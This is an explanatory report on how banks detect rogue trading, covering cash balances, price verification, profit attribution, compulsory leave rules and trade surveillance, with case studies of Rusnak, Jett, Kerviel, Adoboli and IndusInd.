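The projected cash balance of each trading book gave managers another chance to detect rogue trading. Kerviel's main book had a surplus of €1.3 billion at the end of 2007, which shows that cash balances can reveal hidden gains as well as losses. A simple threshold would have flagged honest traders too, because other books on the wider desk had balances just as large. Comparing his book with similar business would have worked better, since another book that traded the same kind of product in Germany averaged a negative balance of €110 million.

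The bank's cash records were also difficult to read. A trader who borrowed €500 million would have a balance €500 million higher the next day, despite earning nothing. In July 2007 the department's treasurer reported two loans of that size to a manager two levels above Kerviel. The manager asked only whether Kerviel needed to renew them, and accepted his answer that a client's repayment had made them unnecessary. The manager could easily have requested the client's name and a record of the payment.

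Some trading arrangements produce too few payments for a bank to use cash as a warning of losses. Most prime brokers demand collateral every day as positions lose value, but Rusnak's required none and settled only once a month. A bank that wants this warning should insist on daily margin, even when a broker is willing to wait.

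## Checking that reported profits are real

Banks estimate a desk's daily profit by valuing its holdings at market prices, so a trader can create a false profit by influencing those prices or exploiting a fault in the calculation. Product control checks the prices through independent price verification, which values positions using sources the trader cannot alter. It checks the calculation through profit attribution, which works out what should have caused the day's result and measures how much remains unexplained.

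### Prices the trader cannot alter

Staff can take the price of a future from the exchange. Many bonds and options trade privately, so staff need a data service or quotes from other dealers to price them. Suppose a trader values a company's bonds, with a face value of $200 million, at 98% of that amount, and three dealers quote 95%, 95.5% and 96%. At the middle quote, the holding is worth $5 million less than the trader reported. Staff should correct the figure and record whether it was too high or too low. Honest errors go in both directions, so a trader whose errors are always in their own favour deserves attention even when each error is small.

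Allfirst's written policy was to revalue positions every month at prices from sources independent of its currency traders. Internal auditors found in 1998 that staff were not doing this, and two years later they confirmed that the monthly prices had become independent. The daily prices, however, were not independent. According to Wachtell Lipton and Promontory Financial Group, risk-control staff used to check printed rates from Reuters, a data service. In 2000 one of them proposed replacing this manual check with a spreadsheet. John Rusnak said he needed access to the rates to monitor his value at risk (VaR), and suggested supplying them from one of his own files. The rates then passed from his Reuters terminal to his personal computer, and then to a database that the front, middle and back offices all used.

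An analyst in the separate risk-assessment department learned of this in July 2000. "This is a failed procedure," she wrote in her notes, adding that traders could manipulate the rates. She asked why the back office did not get the rates itself and was told that Allfirst would not pay $10,000 for another data feed. In 2001, Rusnak's hidden loss grew by about $1.5 million on an average trading day.

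In spring 2001 the analyst and her successor asked Rusnak to email them the spreadsheet. They immediately saw that the cells for the yen and the euro, the currencies he traded most, were linked to his computer and bypassed Reuters. Their department cut its rating of market-risk controls from "Good" to "Weak", but the more visible overall rating fell only to "Acceptable". Managers decided that the back office should still download the rates at Rusnak's terminal, but onto a disk that only its staff could use. Staff began using the disk in October 2001, fourteen months after the analyst had discovered the problem.

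Nobody checked whether Rusnak had already used his access to manipulate prices. Internal auditors were reassured because his current prices matched an independent source. Investigators later found that he had manipulated prices until about April 2001, when the risk-assessment staff obtained his spreadsheet. He had mostly altered forward points, the difference between today's exchange rate and the rate for a later date, to keep his reported losses within his stop-loss limit. The auditors could have discovered this only by comparing his old prices with market rates from the same days.

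An independent price feed would have made Rusnak's losses harder to disguise, though it would not have exposed his fictitious options, because a correct price for an option that does not exist still gives a believable value. Reconciling his daily profit with the general ledger, which Allfirst did not do, would also have made the losses harder to disguise. The investigators concluded that a reconciled figure would have swung wildly and often exceeded the stop-loss limit.

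### Splitting a day's profit into its causes

Profit attribution starts with the reported result and subtracts every part that staff can explain. The table shows one day's result for a desk that holds $500 million of government bonds. A bond's yield is the annual return to someone who buys it at today's price, and the price rises when the yield falls.

| Source of profit | How staff calculate it | Amount |
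|---|---|---|
| Market moves | The bonds gain $400,000 for each fall of 0.01 percentage points in yields, and yields fell by 0.005 points | $200,000 |
| New trades | Customers paid 0.03% above the market price for $100 million of bonds | $30,000 |
| Interest | The bonds earned $75,000, and borrowing the money to hold them cost $55,000 | $20,000 |
| Unexplained remainder | Reported profit minus the amounts above | $2,000,000 |
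| **Reported profit** | | **$2,250,000** |

Market moves could account for the missing $2 million only if yields had fallen by another 0.05 points, ten times as far as they did. The desk has made a mistake, taken a position that staff do not know about, or reported a false profit.

Small remainders are normal because the calculation uses approximations, so a bank can set an amount above which staff must investigate. It should also track the running total, because an unexplained gain of $50,000 a day adds up to $12.5 million over 250 trading days. Unexplained gains need as much attention as unexplained losses, though traders have little reason to question the gains.

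Staff should calculate each amount themselves from market data and outside records. If they copied the figure for new trades from the desk's system, a false trade could account for the whole $2 million. Even then, a 2% gain on $100 million of government bonds should make them ask who paid so much. Attribution also won't reveal a loss that someone has already removed from the reported result, as happened with the profit suspensions at UBS.

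### How Jett booked interest in advance

Joseph Jett, a government bond trader at Kidder Peabody, made the same kind of entry thousands of times. The firm's software would have recorded a false profit of about $2 million for a single such entry. The fullest account is the SEC's final opinion in its case against him, *In the Matter of Orlando Joseph Jett* (2004).

A US Treasury bond pays interest, called the coupon, twice a year and repays its face value when it matures. A dealer can have the Federal Reserve split a bond into these payments, known as strips, which trade individually. The dealer can also exchange a full set of strips for the bond, which is called reconstitution. Apart from a small fee, splitting or reconstituting a bond makes no profit or loss, just as changing a banknote for coins doesn't. The Fed completes the exchange within about a day and does not accept instructions for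 later dates.

Kidder's software nevertheless treated a reconstitution as a sale of strips and a purchase of the bond, and let the trader enter a future settlement date. It recorded the bond at its current price but the strips at the higher price they would theoretically reach by the settlement date. Strips pay no interest before maturity, so their price tends to rise over time. The difference was roughly the interest the bond would earn until settlement, and the software booked it immediately as profit.

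Suppose Jett entered the reconstitution of a $100 million bond with an 8% coupon, to settle in 90 days. The bond earns $8 million of interest a year, so the software would show a profit of about $2 million within seconds. As the market price of the strips rose towards the price in the system, this profit would shrink by about $22,000 a day. It would be $1.3 million after 30 days, $0.7 million after 60 and zero at settlement.

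Jett had to keep entering more reconstitutions to stop his reported profits from disappearing. The table shows what he would have had to enter at the end of each month, using 90-day entries like this one, to report a steady $2 million a month.

| Month | Earlier profit that fades | New false profit needed | Bonds to enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | $2.0 million | $100 million |
| 2 | $0.7 million | $2.7 million | $133 million |
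| 3 | $1.6 million | $3.6 million | $178 million |
| 4 | $2.7 million | $4.7 million | $237 million |
| 5 | $3.7 million | $5.7 million | $283 million |
| 6 | $4.7 million | $6.7 million | $333 million |

By the sixth month, Jett would need more than three times as many bonds to report the same profit. The number had to grow even faster because he also had real losses to cover and was reporting higher profits each year.

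Jett could increase the profit from each entry by choosing a later settlement date. At first the software allowed no more than five business days, which would produce only about $150,000 on the bond in the example. An upgrade in November 1992 allowed any future date, and his longest reconstitution ran for 203 days, enough to produce about $4.5 million. He also favoured bonds with high coupons. An SEC administrative law judge found in the initial decision, *In the Matter of Orlando Joseph Jett* (1998), that the average coupon was 10.25% in his exchanges with the Fed, compared with 8.03% in his customer trades.

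New exchanges grew from about $2 billion in December 1991 to $664 billion in March 1994. From September 1993, Kidder cancelled more than 90% of them before settlement by matching them with opposite entries. It could not have settled them all, because for one bond the open reconstitutions required up to 3.8 times the existing supply of the strips that repay its face value.

| Period | Reported profit | False profit from exchanges | Real trading and interest |
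|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | $32.5 million | $40.4 million | Loss of $7.9 million |
| 1993 | $150.7 million | $198.2 million | Loss of $47.5 million |
| July 1991 to March 1994 | $264.0 million | $338.7 million | Loss of $74.7 million |

An audit manager at General Electric, Kidder's parent company, found that Jett's false profits tended to be larger when his real profits were lower (a correlation of −0.87).

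### Why Kidder took so long to find out

Price verification alone would probably have missed Jett, since the judge found no suggestion that he had entered inappropriate prices. Profit attribution should have caught him, because an exchange with the Fed earns nothing, so any profit reported on one would have been unexplained. Accounting rules also required an adjustment to remove profits on exchanges that had not yet happened. But Kidder had no written policy requiring traders to request one, and Jett had a strong reason not to. His bonus rose from $5,000 for 1991 to $9.3 million for 1993.

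Kidder came close to finding the problem in May 1993. Charles Fiumefreddo, an accountant, noticed Jett's forward positions and told David Bernstein, the assistant to Edward Cerullo, who headed the bond division. They asked Jett whether the forward entries affected profit. According to Bernstein, Jett told him that the software set the prices of the strips to add up to the bond's price plus accrued interest. This was true, but Bernstein said he took it to mean interest up to the day of the entry, not up to the settlement date. He concluded that the entries had no immediate effect on profit and believed this until March 1994. He could have tested this conclusion by watching someone enter a reconstitution, because the effect appeared on the screen within 14 seconds.

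In March 1994 Bernstein noticed that Jett's profits were rising in step with his exchanges. Around the same time, Cerullo asked him to investigate, fearing that such large profits must involve unacceptable risks. The SEC criticised earlier reviews for covering matters such as risk but not whether the profits were real. This time Bernstein worked out that the exchanges had created more than $300 million of profit. Cerullo ordered Jett to settle or cancel them, and the profit disappeared from the books.

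Jett tried to reassure the firm that it would not have to make a large cash payment to the Fed. He was right, but the Fed had never owed Kidder any of the profit either. Kidder fired him on 17 April, and General Electric took a pre-tax charge of $350 million.

### Jett's defence

Jett argued that his strategy was legitimate, that his superiors knew about it and that the firm's reports disclosed it. He said he bought strips to match the reconstitutions and sold bond futures as a hedge, so the profits were real but recorded early. He also blamed Kidder's effort to shrink its balance sheet from September 1993, when Bernstein told him to reduce his positions.

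The SEC rejected each part of this defence. Its expert showed that the costs of borrowing and hedging would have used up almost all the interest from holding the strips. Even while the firm was shrinking its balance sheet, Jett's exchanges added $193.2 million of false profit, and real trading and interest produced a loss of $51.1 million.

The Commission relied partly on what Jett had told his superiors to decide whether they knew about the scheme. He had attributed his profits to customer business and ordinary arbitrage, and in April 1994 he admitted that he had only "presumed" Cerullo knew his approach. The firm's reports listed the exchanges but did not clearly show the profit from them. To calculate it, a reader would have had to recognise internal account numbers and add up as many as 61 strips for each bond. The Commission also found it highly implausible that so many people had understood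 the scheme and let imaginary profits grow when exposure was inevitable. It added that Jett would have been responsible for his own part even if his superiors had ordered the fraud.

Some evidence favoured Jett. The staff who obtained his strips recorded many of his forward exchanges in red notebooks that lay open on a desk, and the judge concluded that Bernstein had looked at them in 1993, though Bernstein denied it. Federal prosecutors did not charge Jett. In a separate arbitration, two of the three arbitrators rejected all of Kidder's claims for money from Jett. The SEC replied that prosecutors face a higher burden of proof and that the arbitrators had made no formal findings.

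The SEC's conclusion is more convincing than Jett's. Several people at Kidder knew that he was entering exchanges weeks or months ahead, but there is little evidence that anyone else understood before March 1994 that these exchanges created his profits.

### One-sided gains at IndusInd

A bank can also report false profits on trades between its own desks. One desk's gain is the other's loss, so the bank as a whole earns nothing. Suppose two desks end an internal contract early, and one gains ₹1 billion while the other loses ₹1 billion. If accountants record the gain as income but the loss as an asset, the bank reports ₹1 billion in false profit. Product control can detect this by checking that the two desks' results on every internal trade sum to zero.

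IndusInd Bank, an Indian private-sector bank, announced on 10 March 2025 that it had found discrepancies in its derivatives accounts. It estimated the cost at about 2.35% of its net worth in its *Disclosure under Regulation 30 of SEBI (Listing Obligations and Disclosure Requirements) Regulations* (2025). Its share price fell 27% the next day.

The bank then hired Grant Thornton, an accounting firm, to find the cause. According to the bank's summary, quoted in Rediff's *Accounting lapses in derivatives to cost IndusInd Bank Rs 1,960 crore* (2025), the main cause was "incorrect accounting of internal derivative trades", especially those that ended early. The cumulative effect on profit was ₹19.6 billion, or about $230 million. PwC, which the bank had hired to check its estimate, arrived at a similar figure, ₹19.8 billion.

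BasisPoint Insight's commentary *IndusInd Bank* explains that the bank recorded gains from ending swaps early as profit, while apparently nobody noticed the unrecognised losses on the other side. The losses built up over five to seven years, according to S&P Global. The bank stopped making internal derivative trades in April 2024, when new central bank rules took effect.

It is less certain who knew about the problem and when. In an interim order that IndusInd Bank (2025) filed with the stock exchanges, India's market regulator, SEBI, cited internal emails and other records. These indicate that staff noticed the incorrect accounting in September 2023 and had estimated its effect at ₹15.7 billion by December, 15 months before the public announcement. SEBI alleged that five senior employees, including the chief executive, Sumant Kathpalia, traded the bank's shares while they had this information.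 It described its findings as preliminary and issued the order without first hearing from the five.

Kathpalia had resigned in April 2025, taking moral responsibility for the discrepancies. Business Standard's *IndusInd Bank invokes clawback provisions against Kathpalia from 2020* (2026) reports that the board dismissed him as an employee on 20 November 2026, after an enquiry by a former High Court judge, and invoked its powers to withhold and reclaim his pay back to his appointment as chief executive in March 2020. This was the bank's own disciplinary decision, not a court judgment. Grant Thornton's main finding concerned incorrect accounting, not unauthorised positions, so IndusInd is not an established case of rogue trading.

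## Requiring traders to take uninterrupted leave

Rusnak, Kerviel and Adoboli could all explain away questions about their trades because they were at work to answer them. Compulsory leave keeps a trader away from work, usually for two unbroken weeks, while a colleague manages the trader's positions and receives the questions instead. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Required Absences from Sensitive Positions* (1996) recommends this because most frauds require the wrongdoer to be continually present.

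### What goes wrong when the trader is away

Many false entries expire or come up for checking within days, so the trader has to keep replacing them. The table shows estimates of how two weeks away would have affected five of the schemes described earlier, if the trader had no access to the bank's systems and no help.

| Trader | Upkeep the scheme needed | Likely effect of two weeks away |
|---|---|---|
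| Rusnak | False late-day trades on most days, to lower his measured risk | Measured risk jumps within days |
| Klein | Moving the clearing date of each false trade before it arrived | The trade enters the comparison with the exchange's records |
| Kerviel | Replacing false trades before the bank tried to confirm them | A failed confirmation, unless the trade started at least 20 days after he left |
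| Jett | New false profits to replace those that faded | A false profit of $2 million shrinks by about $310,000 |
| Iguchi | Paying the interest on bonds he had secretly sold | Perhaps nothing, if no payment fell due |

A stand-in can also expose a scheme because they don't know the trader's excuses. If a broker asks for €600,000 on a position that the desk's records show as hedged, the trader can blame a late booking. A stand-in, who has only the records, has to ask the broker or the back office what the money is for.

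The last two schemes in the table could easily have survived a two-week absence. Jett's reported profit would have fallen, but a quiet fortnight might have explained the drop. In the other scheme, the chance of an interest payment falling due on any one missing bond during those two weeks was only about 1 in 13, because Treasury bonds pay interest twice a year.

Traders who know when they are going away can also prepare. One option in each of Rusnak's false pairs ran for several weeks, so he could have entered a new pair the day before his holiday. The Federal Reserve advises that an absence last long enough for all pending transactions to clear, which for options like these could mean a month or more. Few banks would keep a trader away that long, but banks can get much of the same protection by having the back office confirm every open trade with its counterparty during the fortnight, whatever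 its expiry date.

### How to run the absence

The bank first has to decide which employees must take leave. The Federal Reserve's guidance covers those who can execute transactions, sign for the bank or access its books, and anyone who can influence them. It therefore covers trading assistants too. If Kerviel's assistant had stayed at work while Kerviel was away, the assistant could have kept entering fictitious trades for him.

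The bank should suspend the trader's access to its systems, including from home, on the first day of leave. It also has to stop colleagues from carrying out the trader's instructions, which can include those in a handover note. A trader who leaves a note telling the stand-in to ignore two unconfirmed options because they cancel out is still managing the deception while on leave.

The stand-in should do all of the trader's daily work, because someone who only watches for emergencies may never open the accounts that matter. The stand-in needs to understand the products but should not depend on the trader for a bonus or promotion. They should start from the broker's statements and value the positions afresh, since the trader's own prices may hide losses.

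Messages from brokers, counterparties and control staff should go to the stand-in, with copies to someone outside the desk, because an absent trader who still receives them can send the usual excuse from a phone. The timing of the leave also matters, because an absence over a month-end would have left Kerviel's false provisions in place for Société Générale's monthly check.

Afterwards, someone outside the desk should review what surfaced and compare the fortnight with the weeks around it. Klein, for example, made about 110 cancelled, amended or backdated entries a week. If such entries almost stopped while a trader was away and the stand-in was doing the same business, the bank would have good reason to investigate the earlier ones. The fall would not prove fraud, because an ordinary drop in activity could explain part of it.

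Managers will sometimes want to excuse a trader from leave, for example during a market crisis. The Federal Reserve's guidance allows exceptions but asks managers to document them and tell internal auditors who is exempt and why. This makes it harder for a profitable trader to avoid leave year after year through informal favours.

### The rules in force

The Federal Reserve issued its guidance in December 1996, citing recent trading losses caused by illegal activities. It named no firms, but the losses at Barings, Daiwa and Sumitomo had come to light in the previous two years. The guidance is not law. BankersOnline's *Why Two Weeks?*, an answer to a banker's question, reports that the Federal Reserve's legal staff knew of no law or Federal Reserve regulation on vacations.

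The Committee of European Banking Supervisors (CEBS) adopted guidelines on operational risk in trading in October 2010. The guidelines, published in Polish as *Wytyczne dotyczące zarządzania ryzykiem operacyjnym w działalności związanej z rynkiem* (2010), describe a minimum absence of two consecutive weeks as good practice. During the consultation, banks objected that compulsory holidays might conflict with national labour law. CEBS replied in its *Feedback statement on the consultation paper on the management of operational risks* (2010) that a "desk holiday" would also do, in which the employee keeps working without access to the front office's systems and could spend the time on training or another project.

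India has the strictest rule. The Reserve Bank of India's *Mandatory Leave for Employees Posted in Sensitive Positions or Areas of Operation* (2021) requires banks to put these employees on leave every year without warning. The Reserve Bank's 2015 circular of the same name limited unannounced leave to highly sensitive posts.

| | Federal Reserve, 1996 | CEBS, 2010 | Reserve Bank of India, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
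| Minimum absence | Two consecutive weeks | Two consecutive weeks | 10 working days in one spell each year |
| Access while away | None, directly or through colleagues | None to trading systems, including by mobile device | None, except general company email |
| Advance notice | Not specified | Not specified | Forbidden |
| Alternative to leave | Rotating staff between duties | A desk holiday | None given |
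| Status | Supervisory guidance | Guidelines that national supervisors apply or explain why not | Compulsory for banks |

The Indian rule's main advantage is that it bans advance notice of the leave, so a trader cannot prepare by extending the dates on false trades. This also means that honest employees cannot plan a family holiday around the leave. A bank could let staff book their usual holidays and add an unannounced absence from the desk. The rule's weak point is its exception for email, which lets an absent trader answer queries unless the bank redirects them.

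Two of the three authorities revised their documents in 2025. In October the Federal Reserve removed references to reputational risk but left the two-week absence unchanged. On 28 November the Reserve Bank of India (2025) issued a broad set of directions for commercial banks under the Banking Regulation Act, which included mandatory leave and took effect at once. Each bank's board must approve the list of sensitive posts and review and update the leave policy.

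The European text, the 2010 *Guidelines on the management of operational risk in market-related activities*, still applies. The European Banking Authority (EBA), which replaced CEBS, has stated that CEBS guidelines remain applicable unless expressly repealed. When a member of the public asked in October 2023 whether this included the 2010 guidelines, the EBA rejected the question as already answered. In 2026 its web page for the guidelines still listed them as final.

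National supervisors put the guidelines into practice. Malta's supervisor, the MFSA, for example, set out the same principles in its *Principles for the management of Op Risk in Market Related Activities* (2018). CEBS asked its members to apply the guidelines by 30 June 2011, when Britain was still in the European Union, and the British Bankers' Association commented on both drafts. Because Britain has since left, the EBA's answer does not settle the guidelines' status there.

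### The traders' leave records

Société Générale's investigators found that Kerviel's manager had four times raised his reluctance to take holiday, without effect. Kerviel told investigators after his arrest that his failure to take days off in 2007 should have alerted the management. Instead of asking him again, the bank could have switched off his access for two weeks without his cooperation.

Rusnak took holidays, but Allfirst let him trade during them, according to Wachtell Lipton and Promontory Financial Group. A personnel record would have shown that he was away, although nobody had taken over his book. In 1996, about a year before Rusnak's heavy losses began, the Federal Reserve had warned banks that a leave policy would be effective only if they cut off remote access.

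Leeson's and Iguchi's leave is much less well documented, but their methods suggest what a stand-in might have found. An experienced replacement from London who received Leeson's papers in his absence would have seen the records of account 88888, which Leeson's staff otherwise gave only to him. The replacement would also have had to ask London for the margin that the account needed.

To expose Iguchi through mandatory leave, the bank would have needed to take him off both trading and custody at once. A stand-in who took over only his trading would have seen nothing wrong with the customers' bonds, because Iguchi controlled the custody records, which still listed the missing ones. Even a stand-in in custody might have noticed nothing without checking the securities against an outside statement.

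### Does compulsory leave work?

The newest large survey, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), covers 2,402 cases in 143 countries and territories, reported by members who investigated them. It groups compulsory leave with job rotation, and 27% of the victims had controls in this category. Their median loss was $65,000, compared with $128,000 for the other victims, and their frauds typically lasted 8 months instead of 12.

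These differences do not show that requiring leave halves losses. The full report, ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), gives the same comparison for 17 other controls, and all of them were associated with lower losses. Victims with a code of conduct had a median loss of $100,000, half that of victims without one. Employee support programmes were associated with losses 36% lower. Neither detects fraud in any obvious way, so a likelier explanation is that organisations with such policies are better run in general, as those that require leave probably are too.

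Organisation size seems to explain less. Of organisations with at least 100 employees, 32% had compulsory leave or rotation, compared with 8% of smaller ones. But median losses hardly varied with size. They were $126,000 at the smallest organisations and $100,000 to $123,000 at the rest, so size alone could not produce a gap of $63,000.

The survey also includes only detected frauds. Suppose a company discovers five, with losses of $20,000, $40,000, $130,000, $200,000 and $500,000. The median is $130,000. It then introduces compulsory leave, and stand-ins find two more frauds, of $10,000 and $15,000, that would otherwise have stayed hidden. The median falls to $40,000, although the company has not prevented any of the original losses. The figures also omit any frauds that compulsory leave deters, so the comparison could understate the benefit as well as exaggerate it.

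Some companies that have suffered fraud appear to value compulsory leave. Among those that changed their controls after a fraud, 22% introduced compulsory leave or rotation, according to ACFE, and another 18% modified their existing policy. These changes reflect what managers thought might help, and the survey did not measure the results.

Individual cases show more directly how leave can expose fraud. The Oklahoma Bankers Association (2021) describes an experienced employee at a small bank who handled payments to dealers and the large related suspense accounts. When colleagues asked about the accounts, they accepted her explanations, partly because the audits were such a chore. During one of her very rare vacations, the employee filling in had questions, and nobody could reconcile well over $100,000. She had been stealing the money and falsifying the books. Although she wasn't a trader,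 she had avoided detection by explaining problems in person, as Rusnak and Adoboli had.

None of the seven main rogue traders was caught by a stand-in during leave. This is weak evidence against the control, because Rusnak kept trading on holiday and Kerviel avoided taking leave. Also, a bank that caught a trader during his first absence might never have announced the loss. The seven cases do suggest that banks have often failed to impose leave on the traders for whom the control was most needed.

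An annual absence is also too infrequent to stop a fast-growing loss. The FSA's fine of UBS covered a period of three and a half months. If a trader's yearly leave began on a random date, the chance of it beginning within a period that short would be about 29%. Two absences on independent random dates would raise the chance to about 50%, but Adoboli lost money so quickly that most of it could have gone before an absence exposed his trades.

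## Monitoring trades, messages and behaviour

A bank's surveillance systems can examine every trade, message and login every day, whereas the bank can take a trader off the desk for only a few weeks a year. The systems compare each record with fixed rules, such as a maximum trade size, or with the person's usual behaviour. When a record breaks a rule or looks unusual, the system alerts a supervisor or compliance officer, but most alerts have innocent causes.

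### Five checks Société Générale lacked

After Jérôme Kerviel's fraud, investigators at Société Générale listed five kinds of entry that nobody in the bank's operations division had been checking. They thought analysing these entries would probably have exposed him. The table outlines how each check could work.

| Entries to check | Possible test | Innocent reason for an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled or modified trades | The trader cancels far more than others who trade the same products | Typing errors, or clients who change their minds |
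| Deferred start dates | A trade starts weeks ahead and disappears before confirmation | A client postpones a deal and then drops it |
| Technical counterparties | The counterparty field still says "pending" the next morning | An assistant has not yet filled in the name |
| Positions with a high nominal value | Purchases and sales together exceed a multiple of the desk's limit | Legitimate arbitrage |
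| Non-trading entries during the month | An adjustment changes profit by more than €1 million | A correction for a flaw in the pricing model |

Each test would flag some honest trades, but few honest trades would fail several tests at once. A huge sale is hard to explain innocently if the trader lists the counterparty as "pending", sets the start date three weeks ahead and cancels the trade just before confirmation.

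The bank already had the data for these tests. After the fraud, the investigators searched its equity, fixed-income, currency and commodity trading worldwide for Kerviel's techniques and for warning signs such as untaken leave and fast-growing profits. They found no other fraud of this kind, though a search for known techniques can easily miss new ones.

Cancellation records can be difficult to analyse. *Rogue Trading Control* (Tavia, Lauksio and Kujala, 2018), a student project at Aalto University in Finland, studied about 550,000 rows of cancellations and amendments from a financial institution. The rows came from several systems that used different names for the same things, and cleaning them took tens of hours. A single trade could have between one and about 500 rows, and many amendments were normal for some products. A fair test would therefore compare traders of the same product, but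 one product might not provide enough data. The data also included no known rogue traders, so the students could rank traders by how unusual they looked but could not measure how well the ranking found fraud.

### Messages, access and working hours

Banks also record traders' calls and store their emails and chats. The simplest software searches these for suspicious phrases. From November 2004, Kerviel and his manager at the time exchanged emails about "spiel", their word for bets unrelated to his job that he opened and closed within a day. A search for a standard list of phrases would probably have missed the word, but someone who knew the slang could have learned of the bets more than two years before his positions became enormous.

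Software can instead learn from examples of suspicious and ordinary messages, but it may not work on a different kind of email. Kausar, Muallem and colleagues (2026), in *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework*, trained a classifier on emails from Enron, the failed American energy company, and found that it did not transfer to messages about running facilities. After further training on these messages, it reached an F1 score of 0.974 out of 1. F1 combines the share of suspicious items that a system finds with the share of its alerts that are correct. The test used 2,000 artificial emails written from templates, and many of the suspicious ones were phishing attempts, so the score is weak evidence that the classifier could find a trader who is hiding losses.

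Access logs record who logged in, when, and what they changed. At Société Générale, an alert whenever a trader entered a provision could have caught Kerviel, because assistants normally entered them. Working hours are weaker evidence, since a trader in London may stay late for a client in New York. Kausar and colleagues partly allow for this by measuring how far each person's behaviour differs from that of others in the same role.

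Software vendors recommend combining all these records. Detica NetReveal's *Fraud and Financial Crime sponsored statement* describes a trader whose repeated cancellations, untaken leave and odd login times might each be known to a different department. The argument is sensible, since knowledge of Adoboli's breaks and profit suspensions was similarly divided at UBS. Splunk (2017) presented a system that combined trades, communications and system logs across more than 50 measures, but its slogan, "Detect Rogue Traders!", is a sales claim rather than a measured detection rate.

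### Predicting a desk's next hour

A more ambitious method predicts what a desk will do next and raises an alert when the prediction is badly wrong. In 2020 Neyret, Ouaggag and Allain, in *Trading Desk Behavior Modeling via LSTM for Rogue Trading Fraud Detection*, tried this on four and a half years of real deals from one desk, mainly in Latin American currencies. Ouaggag worked in Société Générale's audit division. The method has five steps:

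1. Summarise the desk's activity each hour in three measures of trading behaviour.
2. Train a neural network on the first four years to predict these measures for the next hour. It uses the previous 48 hours of activity and two indicators of market stress.
3. Subtract each prediction from what actually happened and square the difference.
4. Combine the three errors into one anomaly score.
5. Send an alert if the score exceeds a threshold.

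The score is the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of errors that usually occur together:

a = √[(e − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e − μ)].

Here e is the list of current errors, μ is their recent average and Σ describes how they have recently varied together. Suppose a desk's errors for deals and cancellations have a correlation of 0.9. If both errors are two standard deviations above average, the score is 2.1, because a busy hour could explain both. If the cancellation error is that high but the deal error is average, the score is 4.6.

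The researchers calculated two thresholds and mostly used the lower. For one, they assumed that the errors follow a normal distribution, which is doubtful because squared errors cannot be negative. They set the other from recent scores so that it would flag a fixed share of hours. If that share were 1%, the six-month test of 4,440 hours would produce about 44 alerts even if everyone on the desk were honest.

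Neyret and colleagues could measure how well the network predicted ordinary trading, but not whether it caught fraud, because they had no labelled cases. The network also has to learn from honest trading. If a bank had trained it on Kerviel's desk in 2006 and 2007, it might have learned to treat his cancellations as normal.

Real examples of misconduct are scarce, so researchers often test detection methods on invented ones. *Velocity- and Regime-Aware Detection of Intraday Options Market Manipulation, with Explainable Attribution* (2026) notes this problem and mentions that JPMorgan has used a patented anomaly detector to flag inappropriate trading.

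In a newer experiment, *How to spot outliers*, Peysakhovich and Sieradzki (2026) inserted eight kinds of error into real daily valuations and risk figures for 183 credit-derivative trades at UBS over 129 trading days. The errors included sudden jumps, reversed signs and figures that stayed frozen at an old value. Six statistical tests scored each figure, and the system put the scores on a common scale, weighted them and combined them by voting.

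Across four sets of data, the combined system reached F1 scores of 61% to 79%, compared with 6% to 66% for the best single test. But all six tests missed every frozen value, because a normal figure still looks normal when it stops changing. A simple rule that checked for unchanged figures caught them all. The researchers were looking for system failures, not fraud. But rogue traders also try to make false figures look normal, so banks need fixed rules as well as statistical tests.

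### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a bank has 5,000 traders and one of them is a rogue. A test that catches 95% of rogues and wrongly flags 1% of honest traders will probably flag the rogue, along with about 50 honest traders. A flagged trader therefore has only about a 2% chance of being the rogue.

The table compares this with other designs. The last two rows assume that the two tests make their mistakes independently.

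| Alert rule | Honest traders flagged | Chance of catching the rogue | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test that flags 1% of honest traders | 50 | 95% | 2% |
| One test that flags 0.1% of honest traders | 5 | 95% | 16% |
| Two 1% tests, either of which raises an alert | 99 | 99.8% | 1% |
| Two 1% tests, both of which must agree | 0.5 | 90% | 64% |

Running the first test daily could produce 12,500 false alerts over 250 trading days. At an hour each, checking them would occupy about seven people full time. Money-laundering controls have the same problem. *Hybrid Quantum Algorithms for Trade Surveillance Analytics* (2026) reports that false-positive rates in rule-based systems often exceed 95%. According to Grant Thornton, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has found that some firms' market-abuse systems produce many alerts but little useful information.

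Requiring two tests to agree helps much less when they share a cause of error, such as a hectic day that produces both cancellations and late bookings. Still, in a simulation by Kausar and colleagues with eight malicious employees in each run, requiring several kinds of evidence before confirming an alert cut false positives from 33.7 per run to 0.2, although confirmation took longer. A bank with a trader like Adoboli could lose many millions meanwhile, so it should act on very large unexplained amounts without waiting for a second test.

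### Reports that went to the wrong people

UBS reviewed its own defences in 2008, after the loss at Société Générale. According to the FSA, the reviewers found that reports on cancelled and amended trades did not reveal abnormal patterns. The reviewers also suggested a separate review of controls in the ETF business, where Adoboli later hid his losses.

UBS introduced the Supervisory Control Portal, which drew on its trading and risk systems to send supervisors reports and alerts. In December 2010 a follow-up review concluded that the portal had improved supervision. It also concluded that the bank no longer needed the separate ETF review, because a recent internal audit had covered the desk.

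In April 2011 the ETF desk moved to a new division and its supervision passed from London to the United States. The portal kept sending reports on cancelled, amended and late ETF trades to the old supervisor. Adoboli made most of his real bets in futures, and the portal's report on those did not work until 26 August, 19 days before he confessed. Even then, it went only to the traders on the desk, including Adoboli.

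Internal auditors had noticed part of this problem in June 2010, when they found that desk supervisors did not always receive the reports they needed. They rated it a medium risk, which was too low to reach the board's risk and audit committees. The auditors could also close such issues by reviewing documents, without testing whether the fix worked. In July 2011 they raised a more serious concern about who was responsible for checking that the alert system received complete data. Managers had until the end of the year to resolve it.

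A simple test could have revealed that the reports were going to the wrong people. Someone enters a harmless practice trade, cancels it, and asks the desk's supervisor whether the report arrived. A bank should repeat this test whenever a desk changes supervisor.

### Billions of orders that JPMorgan did not check

JPMorgan's surveillance system never received some of the data it was supposed to check. The CFTC's *Order Instituting Proceedings* (2024), a settlement with the American futures regulator, describes gaps affecting at least 30 trading venues, some dating back to 2014 or earlier. On one US exchange, the bank failed to monitor billions of order messages, more than 99% of the total, between 2014 and 2021. Most came from three algorithmic trading firms that traded through JPMorgan, rather than from its own traders.

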